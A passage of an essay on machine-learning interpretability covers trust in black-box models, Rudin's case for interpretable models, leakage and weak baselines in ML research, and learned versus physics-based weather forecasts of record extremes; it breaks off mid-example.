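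Even so, a doctor has to know what preeclampsia does to recognise the path through it as the right one. If nobody knows the cause of an illness, nobody can fully check whether the model's path matches it. The doctor's ignorance of the cause made it hard for her to choose similar patients, and it also makes it hard for her to judge the model's reasoning. Looking inside the model would help her most when it revealed a plainly bad reason, such as the film classifier's use of actors' names.

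### Evidence from outside the model

Sullivan worries more about weak links between a model and the world than about opacity, and compares the mole classifier and Deep Patient with a third network that is about as opaque.

Wang and Kosinski trained that network on photographs from dating websites, all of white Americans who had stated their sexual orientation. They then gave it pictures of two people, one gay and one straight, and it had to tell which was which. With five pictures of each person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

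Sullivan rejects that conclusion. As Wang and Kosinski noted, many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, and these have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. She also cites independent research that counts against the theory. A complete account of the network's calculations would not supply the missing evidence that hormones shape faces. If other research had established that link, the network could have helped explain it while remaining opaque.

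Sullivan grants that a person who knew only a model's inputs and outputs would learn very little from it. But researchers usually know how they trained and tested a network, and they can check roughly which parts of an image affect the network's answer. She considers this knowledge enough, provided the outside evidence is strong.

Her argument is about understanding a subject, which is a different aim from trusting a prediction. The face network might predict very well how users of those websites describe themselves without explaining why. But the link also matters for trust when conditions change. If the network relies on grooming, a change in fashion could ruin its predictions, whereas a biological cue would probably last longer.

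Outside evidence still can't show which cues a particular network uses. Doctors may know that certain trends in vital signs come before sepsis without knowing whether the network that scored Bed 4 responds to them. The appearance of a mole is good evidence of cancer, but Sullivan notes that the mole classifier is unreliable on darker skin because its developers trained it mainly on white skin.

### The charge of a double standard

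People constantly rely on experts, and on their own eyes, without knowing how either works. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics of black boxes set an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their case to two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if they are, demanding more transparency from them is a mistake.

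Psychologists have found evidence that people misjudge their own reasons. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes an experiment in which Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

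Blackman and Veerapen find a similar double standard in medicine. Doctors diagnose some illnesses as idiopathic, meaning the cause is unknown, and reach other diagnoses only by ruling out the alternatives. Patients still consent to treatment based on these diagnoses, and Blackman and Veerapen think a diagnosis supported by a black box is no greater an obstacle to consent.

Peters challenges the first premise. He accepts that people often misreport why they made a decision, but argues that giving a reason can change what they do next. Suppose a manager says she turned down an applicant for lack of experience. She may be wrong about her motive, but she now has some incentive to judge the next applicant by experience too, which makes her easier to predict. A separate program that explains a network's decisions has no such effect on the network. How much this matters depends on how often people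 live up to the reasons they give, and Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent in this way. The contrast is also less clear for a language model that writes out its reasons before it answers, since that text affects what it writes next.

Hill disputes the second premise. He grants that human thinking is opaque, but argues that it is opaque in a stable, fairly uniform way that people have long observed. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly, so their hidden processes may produce mistakes that nobody expects. For example, people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an algorithm could produce new forms of discrimination that are hidden in new ways.

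This is a good reply to the comparison with experts and eyesight. People know that a witness who saw a face in fog may be mistaken, even if they don't understand the retina. Psychologists have also found that people give too much weight to recent events and stick too closely to the first number they hear. Courts and hospitals can guard against familiar kinds of error with appeals and second opinions. But a radiologist's experience of her colleagues' mistakes would not have prepared her for a network that identifies a collapsed lung by detecting the tube used to treat it.

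Such differences can also be useful. A specialist told Smithsonian Magazine that a radiologist will catch some of the 5% of cases that a machine misses, because human and machine intelligence are of different kinds. In the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, the philosopher Ramón Alvarado notes that pigeons can quickly learn to spot cancerous masses on X-rays, but he doesn't think this justifies getting rid of radiologists. To work well with a machine, though, a radiologist has to know when to overrule it. Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that knowing a little about how these systems work makes it easier to tell when one is misleading you.

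Hill shows why a new model deserves more caution than a familiar kind of expert, but not that trust requires understanding. He concedes that opaque AI might not differ in any relevant way from human experts if there were only one kind of it, it changed as slowly as people do, and people had observed it for as long as they have observed each other. In that case, long experience would justify the trust, as a reliabilist would expect. A hospital could gain some of that experience by keeping a model unchanged and recording its errors, but it would have to start again after a major update.

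### Could anyone understand a large model?

If trust required complete understanding, nobody could trust a large model, because a full description of its calculations would be too complicated for a person to follow.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that people need only enough evidence to answer the four questions about one type of task, not a reconstruction of the whole network, and that partial evidence still counts. Studies of smaller models at least show that such networks can form general procedures. Feucht and colleagues found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later layers convert this to February. This general procedure gives some reason to expect correct answers to untested sums, as long as the model keeps using it. Diagnosis is much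 less tidy than addition, and researchers are unlikely to find such a compact procedure for it.

Mangalam and Kiyono also settle for partial understanding. They would like to know which measurements raised a particular patient's score and whether those measurements make medical sense.

Blackman and Veerapen doubt that even this much is necessary. Suppose a black box recommends a treatment. If the doctor has other relevant knowledge, she can weigh the recommendation against it without an explanation. If she has none, she can't judge the explanation either, and has to rely on the model's test results. But many doctors fall between these two cases. The doctor at Bed 4 doesn't know whether her patient will develop sepsis, but she knows enough to be suspicious if she learns that the score depends mainly on a list of medicines.

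### Feeling that one understands

People are poor judges of their own understanding. Young (2022) reports that, according to Bonezzi and colleagues, people demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. Rozenblit and Keil found that people confident they understood a familiar mechanism discovered how little they knew when asked to explain it. A plausible explanation of a black box could create the same false confidence. Claude's explanation of how it adds numbers is wrong, but it would satisfy most readers, and nothing in its wording reveals the error. Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that doctors struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones, and that the inaccurate ones can mislead them.

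Defenders of understanding can reply that these people lacked it. Someone who understands a model should be able to predict how its answers will change when its inputs or internal parts change, and other people can check those predictions. If the doctor at Bed 4 believes that the score depends on lactate, a substance measured in the blood, her hospital can change the lactate value in a copy of the record and run the network again. If the score stays at 73%, she has misunderstood the network, however convincing its explanation seemed.

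## The view that the black box should be replaced

Rudin would avoid misleading explanations by not using a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she points out that a post-hoc explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time. If it always agreed, the explanation could replace the black box. For high-stakes decisions, such as who gets bail or a loan, she wants modellers to look for an interpretable model from the start.

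The usual objection is that an interpretable model will predict less well. Rudin calls it a myth that this must be so, particularly for tabular data, meaning data that fit in a table whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 facts about a person, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with a model that a search algorithm called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. The CORELS model predicts an arrest within two years for

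- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the county's data, it made correct predictions and false alarms at about the same rates as COMPAS. Users are also less likely to make mistakes with it. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

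The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence for Rudin's claim, though, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and she thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it. She also cites studies in which flexible learned models predicted re-arrest no better than simple ones, and these are more relevant.

### Many models that predict equally well

Rudin's general argument starts from the observation that many different models can predict the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a Japanese film that shows four conflicting views of the same murder. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines the *Rashomon set* as all the models in a class whose error is within a chosen margin θ of the lowest error in that class. If the best decision tree is wrong 28% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the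 set contains every tree that is wrong at most 29% of the time.

In 2018, for example, the American credit-scoring company FICO released data on borrowers for a competition to build a black box and explain it. The data included 23 facts about each person's credit history and whether they defaulted. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the organisers thought that no model of these data could be both interpretable and accurate. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model anyway. It calculates a score for each category of information, such as missed payments, and combines the scores. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports that this work won the competition's FICO recognition award.

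The team compared their model with several others by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

| Model | AUC on held-out borrowers |
|---|---|
| Interpretable two-layer additive model | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine (a flexible method that draws a curved boundary) | 0.799 |
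| Neural network with eight layers | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the earlier ones) | 0.789 |
| Random forest | 0.757 |

Each score varied by 0.02 to 0.03 across ten test sets, so the order of the top five means little. A single decision tree with seven leaves was right about 72% of the time, which is typical of the models in the table. The team's earlier account, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), explains that each of the 23 columns was already meaningful, so an algorithm did not need to construct better inputs.

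The models had similar scores but relied on different information. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one column at a time and measured how much worse each model became. When they scrambled the share of available credit that borrowers were using, the logistic regression's error measure rose by 23%, while the additive model's barely changed. The additive model depended more on how often people had recently applied for credit.

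The statistician Bruce Hoadley had described something similar in his comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. At Fair Isaac (now FICO), he found that all his credit models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well. A readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

### From noise to simple models

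Semenova and colleagues argue in five steps that noise explains both why so many models do equally well and why some of them are simple. Noise here means randomness in the outcome that the inputs can't account for. For example, two prisoners with identical records may leave on the same day, and one finds a job while the other is arrested again.

1. Noise makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases, and chance then reverses a share ρ of the outcomes. The model's new error is e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ, which equals ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. If ρ is 20%, a model with 5% error now has 23%, and one with 10% error now has 26%. The gap between them has shrunk from 5 points to 3. Meanwhile the variance of the score on a single case, e(1 − e), has risen for the better model from 0.05 to 0.18.
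2. With more variance, a model's score on its training data is a poorer guide to its score on new cases, so flexible models overfit more.
3. The modeller notices this in validation and switches to a simpler class of models. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, the usual validation procedure chose shallower decision trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models come close to the best one. The researchers found this in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.
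5. A large set of good models probably contains some that are simpler still. Imagine every model as a point on a map, with similar models close together, and suppose that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ. If the region of good models has room for four separate circles of radius δ, each circle contains a simple model, so there are at least four good simple models.

If all five steps hold, the modeller loses no accuracy by choosing a simple model. But Semenova and colleagues prove the steps only for particular cases, and they describe their aim as showing that each is reasonable in some natural setting. The second step also depends on the amount of data. Their limit on overfitting shrinks as the number of cases grows, so a bank with ten million loans could use a more complicated model than a bank with ten thousand, even if the outcomes were just as noisy. And the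 fifth step fails if the risk depends on an intricate combination of inputs that no simple model closely approximates. The theory gives modellers a good reason to look for a simple model but doesn't guarantee that they will find an accurate one.

Rudin and colleagues give practical advice that allows for this. They recommend fitting black boxes first to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with an interpretable model. How the modeller searches makes a difference. Breiman and his colleagues published a tree-building method called CART in 1984, which chooses splits one at a time by rules of thumb. Newer methods search for the tree that minimises

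share of cases wrong + λ × number of leaves,

where λ is the accuracy the modeller will give up to remove one leaf. With λ at 0.01, a tree with 7 leaves and 28% error scores 0.35, and a tree with 20 leaves and 26% error scores 0.46, so the method picks the smaller tree. A full search would once have taken far too long, but one of the newer methods found the seven-leaf credit tree in about eight seconds. CART rarely finds a tree that belongs to the Rashomon set, so a study that compares a new neural network with a CART tree doesn't show how well trees can predict.

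### Additive models

Rudin often recommends the *generalised additive model*, which draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. For an outcome with probability p, its form is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here β₀ sets the baseline, and each f is a curve that converts one input into a number of points. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, so each extra year of age adds the same number of points. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted an additive model to the risk of dying from pneumonia. In their model, age makes no difference to the risk up to 50. The risk then rises with age, steeply after 66, and levels off at about 90.

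Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, which makes β₀ about −2.2. The age curve adds 0.35 points for a patient of 86, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1 point. If nothing else about this patient raises or lowers the risk, the total is −0.85 and the probability of death is

1/(1 + e^0.85) = 30%.

For a patient of 40 with the same fever, the age curve subtracts 0.27, which gives a total of −1.47 and a probability of 19%. A doctor can read each number off a graph and see that the fever matters more than the difference in age.

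In this form, the model can't represent how one input changes the effect of another. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for 10 pairs of inputs, which an algorithm selected from the 1,035 possible pairs. The term for age and cancer shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project to help hospitals decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. On one of its datasets, a neural network predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that the rule-based model produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. London discusses this pattern.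 Doctors at the next project meeting thought it was probably real, since patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care.

The researchers assumed the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that fault, for instance by retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they abandoned the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead, in which anyone could see and change the weight on asthma.

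About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to 14,199 patients from the project. It had an AUC of 0.858 on held-out patients, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma lowered the predicted risk in this model too. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason, and nobody in the original project had noticed these two effects. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, so the researchers checked the data and found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, apparently because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

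A doctor can repair the model by deleting a curve or redrawing it. If having asthma subtracted 0.3 points, the feverish 86-year-old would have a predicted risk of 24% with asthma, and deleting the curve would raise it to 30%. The repaired model would look worse in a held-out test, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. A hospital that chose between the two versions by AUC would therefore tend to keep the dangerous one. To get the correct number, the doctor has to redraw the curve from medical knowledge, because the data hardly show what happens to asthma patients who don't get the extra care.

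Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under normal care. It needs repair only if doctors use it to choose treatments. London reads the case similarly. Still, reading the model led people to notice that the two uses differ, which they could not have learned from accuracy figures.

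Reading a whole model becomes less practical as it grows. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using almost 4,000 inputs for each patient. Its AUC was 0.783, compared with 0.784 for boosted trees, but it had more than 4,000 curves. The researchers examined only the six most important curves for each of three patients. Each prediction is easy to break down, but few doctors would check the whole model for another pattern like the one for asthma.

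### Manholes in New York

Rudin came to her view through work that began in 2007 on New York's electricity grid, where her team tried to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and equipment records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines predicted no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team find errors in the data and redefine the problem. Rudin writes that this improved the predictions substantially, whereas switching algorithms on a fixed dataset changed performance by 1% at most.

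*Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool that gave experts a profile of each manhole. The team used it to remove outliers and inputs that only appeared predictive. If the records wrongly link a cable to failures that happened elsewhere, the cable will look dangerous, and an engineer who sees its history may spot the mistake. But the same engineer could also study the manholes a black box ranks highest. Rudin's experience shows that expert criticism can matter more than the choice of algorithm, but nobody gave a second team the same engineers and a black box to find out how much the readable formula contributed.

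### Does the black box predict better at all?

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) checked claims that complicated models predict civil wars better than logistic regression does. Their literature search found 12 papers on predicting civil wars that tested their predictions on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 had errors, and these were the only four that claimed complicated models were better.

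All four errors were forms of leakage. In one paper, researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Many countries' economic records have gaps, and software can estimate the missing values from the other columns. If those columns include whether a war broke out, the estimates will contain information about the outcome, which a flexible model may detect. Two other papers reused a dataset with gaps filled in this way. The fourth used inputs that were close proxies for civil war. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complicated models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

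Kapoor and Narayanan found these mistakes by examining the code, as none was visible in the text of the papers. They divide leakage into eight types, in three groups. Four types arise when researchers don't keep training and test data apart. Researchers may have no test set, prepare all the data together, choose inputs using all the data, or leave copies of the same case in both sets. Another type is an input the model shouldn't have, such as a prescription for blood pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. The remaining three arise when the test cases differ from the cases the claim is about. The test cases may predate the training data, come from the same people as the training data, or exclude the difficult cases.

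Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* has a running list of papers affected by leakage. In May 2024 it covered 648 papers in 30 fields. In one review of research on predicting court decisions, 156 of 171 papers had problems. Because the list collects reviews that found errors, it can't show what share of all studies are wrong. Leakage can also inflate the scores of simple models. But 648 affected papers are enough to show that a reported win for a black box needs checking before anyone relies on it.

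Theory-informed models have these problems too. One of the 12 civil war papers reported that a model whose inputs came from political theory outperformed the other models, with an AUC of 0.85. The test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUC and found that the model was not significantly better than the others.

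### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

A learned model can also look better because it was compared with a poor alternative. Physicists describe the flow of air or water with partial differential equations, which standard programs solve step by step on a grid. Trained neural networks can produce approximate solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers claiming that such a network outperformed a standard program. They judged that 60 of these comparisons (79%) used a weak baseline, one that underestimated what standard methods could do.

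Many papers compared the time a network took to produce a rough answer with the time the standard program took to produce a very accurate one. But the standard program can also produce a rough answer quickly. For a flow in two dimensions, doubling the width of the grid cells leaves a quarter as many cells, and the program can usually take time steps twice as long, so it does an eighth of the work. After three doublings it does 1/512 of the work. A comparison that ignored the loss of accuracy would count this as a 512-fold speedup, even though the program is the same. Other papers compared the network with a standard method that was much slower than the best one available.

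McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. One network's reported speed advantage fell from about 1,000 times to 7 times. Another network, which had appeared to be 12 times faster, was 35 to 500 times slower.

They also found signs that researchers leave out unfavourable results. Among the 76 papers claiming to beat standard methods, 80% mentioned the advantage in speed or computation in the abstract. In a sample of 60 papers on a type of network that specialists know to be slower than standard methods, only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract, and only 12% reported it anywhere.

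This research compares learned models with theory-driven ones, mainly on speed, so it doesn't directly support Rudin's claim about interpretable models. It covers only one area of physics, and its search ended in April 2023. It also excludes weather forecasting, where the case for learned models is much stronger.

### What a fair comparison requires

Taken together, the advice of Kapoor and Narayanan and of McGreivy and Hakim implies that researchers who compare two kinds of model should

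1. remove duplicate cases, then set the test cases aside before filling in gaps or choosing inputs;
2. give each model only the information that people will have when they need the prediction;
3. test on the population and period the claim is about, with all of a person's records on the same side of the split;
4. use the best current version of the older or simpler method, and consult someone who specialises in it;
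5. compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time when one can be exchanged for the other;
6. report how uncertain the difference is, and include the datasets on which the new method lost.

Kapoor and Narayanan also want an independent party to hold the test data whenever possible, so that model builders can't see them.

Rudin's evidence should meet the same standard. The credit comparison covers several strong methods and reports the variation between test sets, which is 0.02 to 0.03. With that much variation, the comparison could easily miss a real difference of 0.01, which might matter to a lender with millions of customers. The researchers who ran the comparison had also built the model that ranked first, so they had a stake in the result, as the developers of the fluid networks did.

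Fair comparisons would matter even more if governments adopted either of two rules that Rudin proposes. The stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurately interpretable methods perform on the same task. Under either rule, a company selling a black box would have a reason to put little effort into the interpretable model. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this, but the fluid papers suggest that a weak baseline can go unchallenged for years.

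### Where the argument is weaker

Rudin doesn't claim that simple models can match neural networks at everything. Her theory relies on noisy outcomes. Very complicated networks dominate image and language tasks, where she regards the labels as having little noise, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin and colleagues also allow exceptions where nobody needs a reason for the output, as when software outlines an organ on a scan, or where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model.

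Some tasks fall between Rudin's two categories. When a network predicts from a chest X-ray whether a patient will die within a year, the input is an image and the outcome is very noisy. Because of the noise, many models should predict about equally well, but a short formula based on individual pixels is probably not one of them. Rudin suggests making image models partly interpretable, for example by having them compare a new image with past cases, and she says this need not reduce accuracy.

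Accuracy gaps also occur on tabular data. On one of the pneumonia datasets, the neural network's AUC was 0.09 higher than logistic regression's, though an additive model might have closed part of that gap. On the other, the network's lead over logistic regression was about 0.02, and the additive model's was 0.014. Rudin and colleagues mention that researchers had to compile a special collection of "hard" tabular datasets because algorithms rarely differ in performance. The collection also shows that the choice of algorithm matters on some datasets. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. She has worked on many such problems, so her experience is useful evidence, but a hospital still has to compare the models on its own data. If a gap remains after a serious attempt to close it, London's point that less accurate models also harm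 patients fully applies.

Choosing a simple model from the Rashomon set also doesn't ensure that the model will work elsewhere. The thousand linear models of eye pressure that D'Amour and colleagues built were all readable and equally accurate in Britain, but their accuracy varied for people from other backgrounds. Rudin and colleagues' software lists every small decision tree that predicts well on a dataset, so that experts can reject the ones that contradict what they know, but this helps only when the experts have the relevant knowledge.

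A readable model also does not necessarily describe its subject accurately. Rudin notes that past crimes help to predict future ones without causing them. A judge could check by hand how the three CORELS rules produced a prediction, but could not learn from them whether young men in Broward County commit more crimes or the police just arrest them more readily.

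## Does the advantage hold in conditions the model never saw?

A held-out test can't show whether the winning model will stay ahead when conditions change. Economists have measured this for predictions about gambles, and the theories held up better than the black boxes. Meteorologists have measured it for record-breaking weather. Their early results also favoured theory, but two studies from October 2026 overturned much of that finding for heat and cold.

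### Taking a model to a new group of people

Andrews and colleagues took their 44 groups of subjects from 14 studies. Within a group, the random forest predicted only slightly better than the economic models. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the forest's. Kernel regression, a flexible method that predicts an answer mainly from the answers to similar lotteries, did about as well as the forest.

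They then fitted each method to one group, kept the fitted model fixed, and used it to predict another group's answers. A model's *transfer error* is its error in that other group:

transfer error = √(average of (predicted sum − reported sum)²).

An error of $5 may be poor in one group and excellent in another, depending on the size of the prizes and how much people's answers vary. The economists therefore also calculated a *normalised transfer error*, which is the transfer error divided by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. If a model is off by $6 where the best-fitting method would be off by $3, its normalised transfer error is 2. A score of 1 means that fitting a model to the new group would not have reduced the error.

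There are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to pick one group for fitting and another for testing. The table shows the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results.

| Method | Transfer error | Normalised transfer error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $2.56 to $16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Prospect theory | $2.46 to $15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Kernel regression | $2.75 to $33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 |
| Random forest | $2.71 to $31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

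In the easiest transfers, all four methods did about equally well. In the hardest, the black boxes' errors were about twice as large in dollars as the theories'. The forest's error was rarely much lower than prospect theory's but sometimes more than four times as high. These figures date from 2023. A later version of the study, in Wu's dissertation *Computational Methods in Economics* (2026), reports the same pattern.

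The ranges also support a prediction about a 45th group, provided it comes from the same population of groups as the others. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't give this guarantee, because it covers only new cases from a familiar source. With 45 groups there are 45 × 44 possible pairs, and beforehand each is equally likely to be the one whose error we want to predict. Of these, 44 × 43, or 43/45 of the total, involve only groups already in the data, and about 95% of those have errors below the upper limit in the table. The chance that the new error is below that limit is therefore at least 0.95 × 43/45, or 91%, and the chance that it falls between the two limits is at least 81%.

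The next group might not resemble the others. An insurer's customers, for example, may differ from the students and volunteers who take part in experiments. Andrews and colleagues therefore recalculated the upper limits, assuming that groups like the next one were over- or underrepresented in their data by some factor. Whatever factor they allowed, the worst-case limit for prospect theory was no higher than the forest's.

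### New people or new gambles?

One of the 14 studies presented the same 27 lotteries to people in 29 countries, and 23 of them to people in a thirtieth. When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested models across only these countries, the theories and the black boxes had almost identical ranges of transfer error. The forest's particular difficulty was therefore with new gambles rather than new people.

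An example adapted from theirs shows why. Suppose people in one group value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A modeller fits expected utility to this answer and gets α = 0.58. A decision tree fitted to the same answer predicts $3 for every lottery, because that is the only value in its data. If a second group values the same lottery at $4, both models are off by $1.

Now a third group considers a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and values it at $11. Expected utility predicts

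(0.1 × 20^0.58 + 0.9 × 10^0.58)^(1/0.58) = $10.87.

The tree still predicts $3, although nobody would take $3 in place of a lottery that pays at least $10. The theory uses the same curve for how much people value money in every lottery, so an answer about one gamble helps predict answers about the others.

If this explanation is right, it should be possible to predict from the lotteries alone where the forest will do badly. Andrews and colleagues tried to predict the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's without using the subjects' answers. Information about the lotteries cut the squared error of this prediction by 70%. The most useful single predictor was whether the prizes varied at all in the group used for fitting. In three groups they did not, and the forest's error in transfers from those groups averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times in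 all other transfers.

This makes the main result weaker evidence against black boxes than it looks. No sensible modeller would fit a forest to lotteries that all have the same prizes and then use it to price lotteries with different prizes. The gap also narrowed when the economists fitted the models to three groups at a time. But the forest still did worse on average in the ordinary transfers, and a modeller can't always tell beforehand which missing cases will matter.

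The theories' advantage came from their assumptions about how one gamble relates to another, not just from being less flexible. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the full version of prospect theory can fit almost any pattern of answers. Wu cites a similar finding by Gechter and colleagues, who compared recommendations for cash payments to families, the kind of program that PROGRESA pioneered. In new settings, models of family decisions produced better recommendations than black boxes.

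A modeller can also give a network some of a theory's assumptions. In *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, researchers trained a neural network on artificial data generated from an economic theory, then adjusted it with real data. The resulting network priced options (contracts to buy or sell at a set price) substantially better than either the theory or a network trained only on real data.

### How the two kinds of weather forecast are made

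The leading theory-driven weather model is the Integrated Forecasting System of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Forecasters first estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining observations with a recent short forecast, a step called data assimilation. A program then solves the equations for the motion of air on a grid, a few minutes at a time, until it reaches the day they want to forecast.

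Small errors in the starting state grow, so the centre runs the model many times from slightly different starting states. The resulting *ensemble* had 50 members in the studies below. If 15 of them predict temperatures above 35°C in London, the raw forecast probability is 30%. The centre also produces HRES, a single forecast at high resolution.

A learned weather model replaces the physics equations with a neural network. It takes in the state of the atmosphere and outputs the state some hours later, which then becomes the next input. It is trained on decades of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere since the mid-twentieth century. It can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, whereas the physics model needs a supercomputer.

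Learned models still depend on physics in two ways. ERA5 fills the gaps between past observations with an older version of the European physics model, and most of the networks start from a state produced by data assimilation. Learned and physics-based forecasts therefore differ mainly in how they get from today's weather to next week's.

There is good reason to expect physics-based models to work better in unprecedented weather, because the equations of motion apply in the same way at 41°C as at 39°C, even if the previous record was 40°C. A neural network learns only from examples, and it has none from that place beyond the record. Some learned models also lack the butterfly effect, the sensitivity to small changes, which suggests that a model can forecast well without having the right dynamics.

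### Removing hurricanes from the training data

Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a network can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and another had every tropical cyclone in categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-step scale, removed. They then tested both versions on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

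The two versions forecast global weather about equally well, so an ordinary held-out test would hardly have distinguished them. But the version that had seen only weaker storms could not accurately forecast the category 5 storms. It had not learned from the weaker storms how a storm becomes much stronger.

For other versions, the researchers removed strong storms from the training data in only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions had some success with category 5 storms in that region, so the network could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another. The experiment used one model that produces a single forecast, and newer models may do better. But because the researchers controlled the training data, the experiment is stronger evidence about extrapolation than a comparison of finished models whose training differs in many ways.

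### The first verdict on record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the physics-based model HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record heat, cold and wind across the world. They counted an event after 2017 as a record if it was more extreme than anything in ERA5 for that place between 1979 and 2017.

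The learned models predict average weather well, but they underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much. Their errors grew the further an event exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that such models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented conditions. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

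The researchers did not find that HRES, the physics-based model, was better in every case. In a May 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues noted that learned models predict the paths of tropical cyclones better than HRES but their strength worse. Learned models also forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well, but they did worse than HRES on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

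### Why a perfect average looks too low

All three learned models in that comparison give a single forecast. GraphCast's developers trained it to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. The developers of Pangu-Weather and FuXi used absolute error, which favours the median. Two groups of researchers replied to Zhang and colleagues that forecasting an average could by itself make a model look bad on extreme days.

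Suppose the temperature on a certain kind of summer day is equally likely to be 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42°C, and no information available beforehand could narrow this down. The mean and median are both 38°C, so the best single forecast by either measure is 38°C every time. Over 1,000 such days, its errors cancel out.

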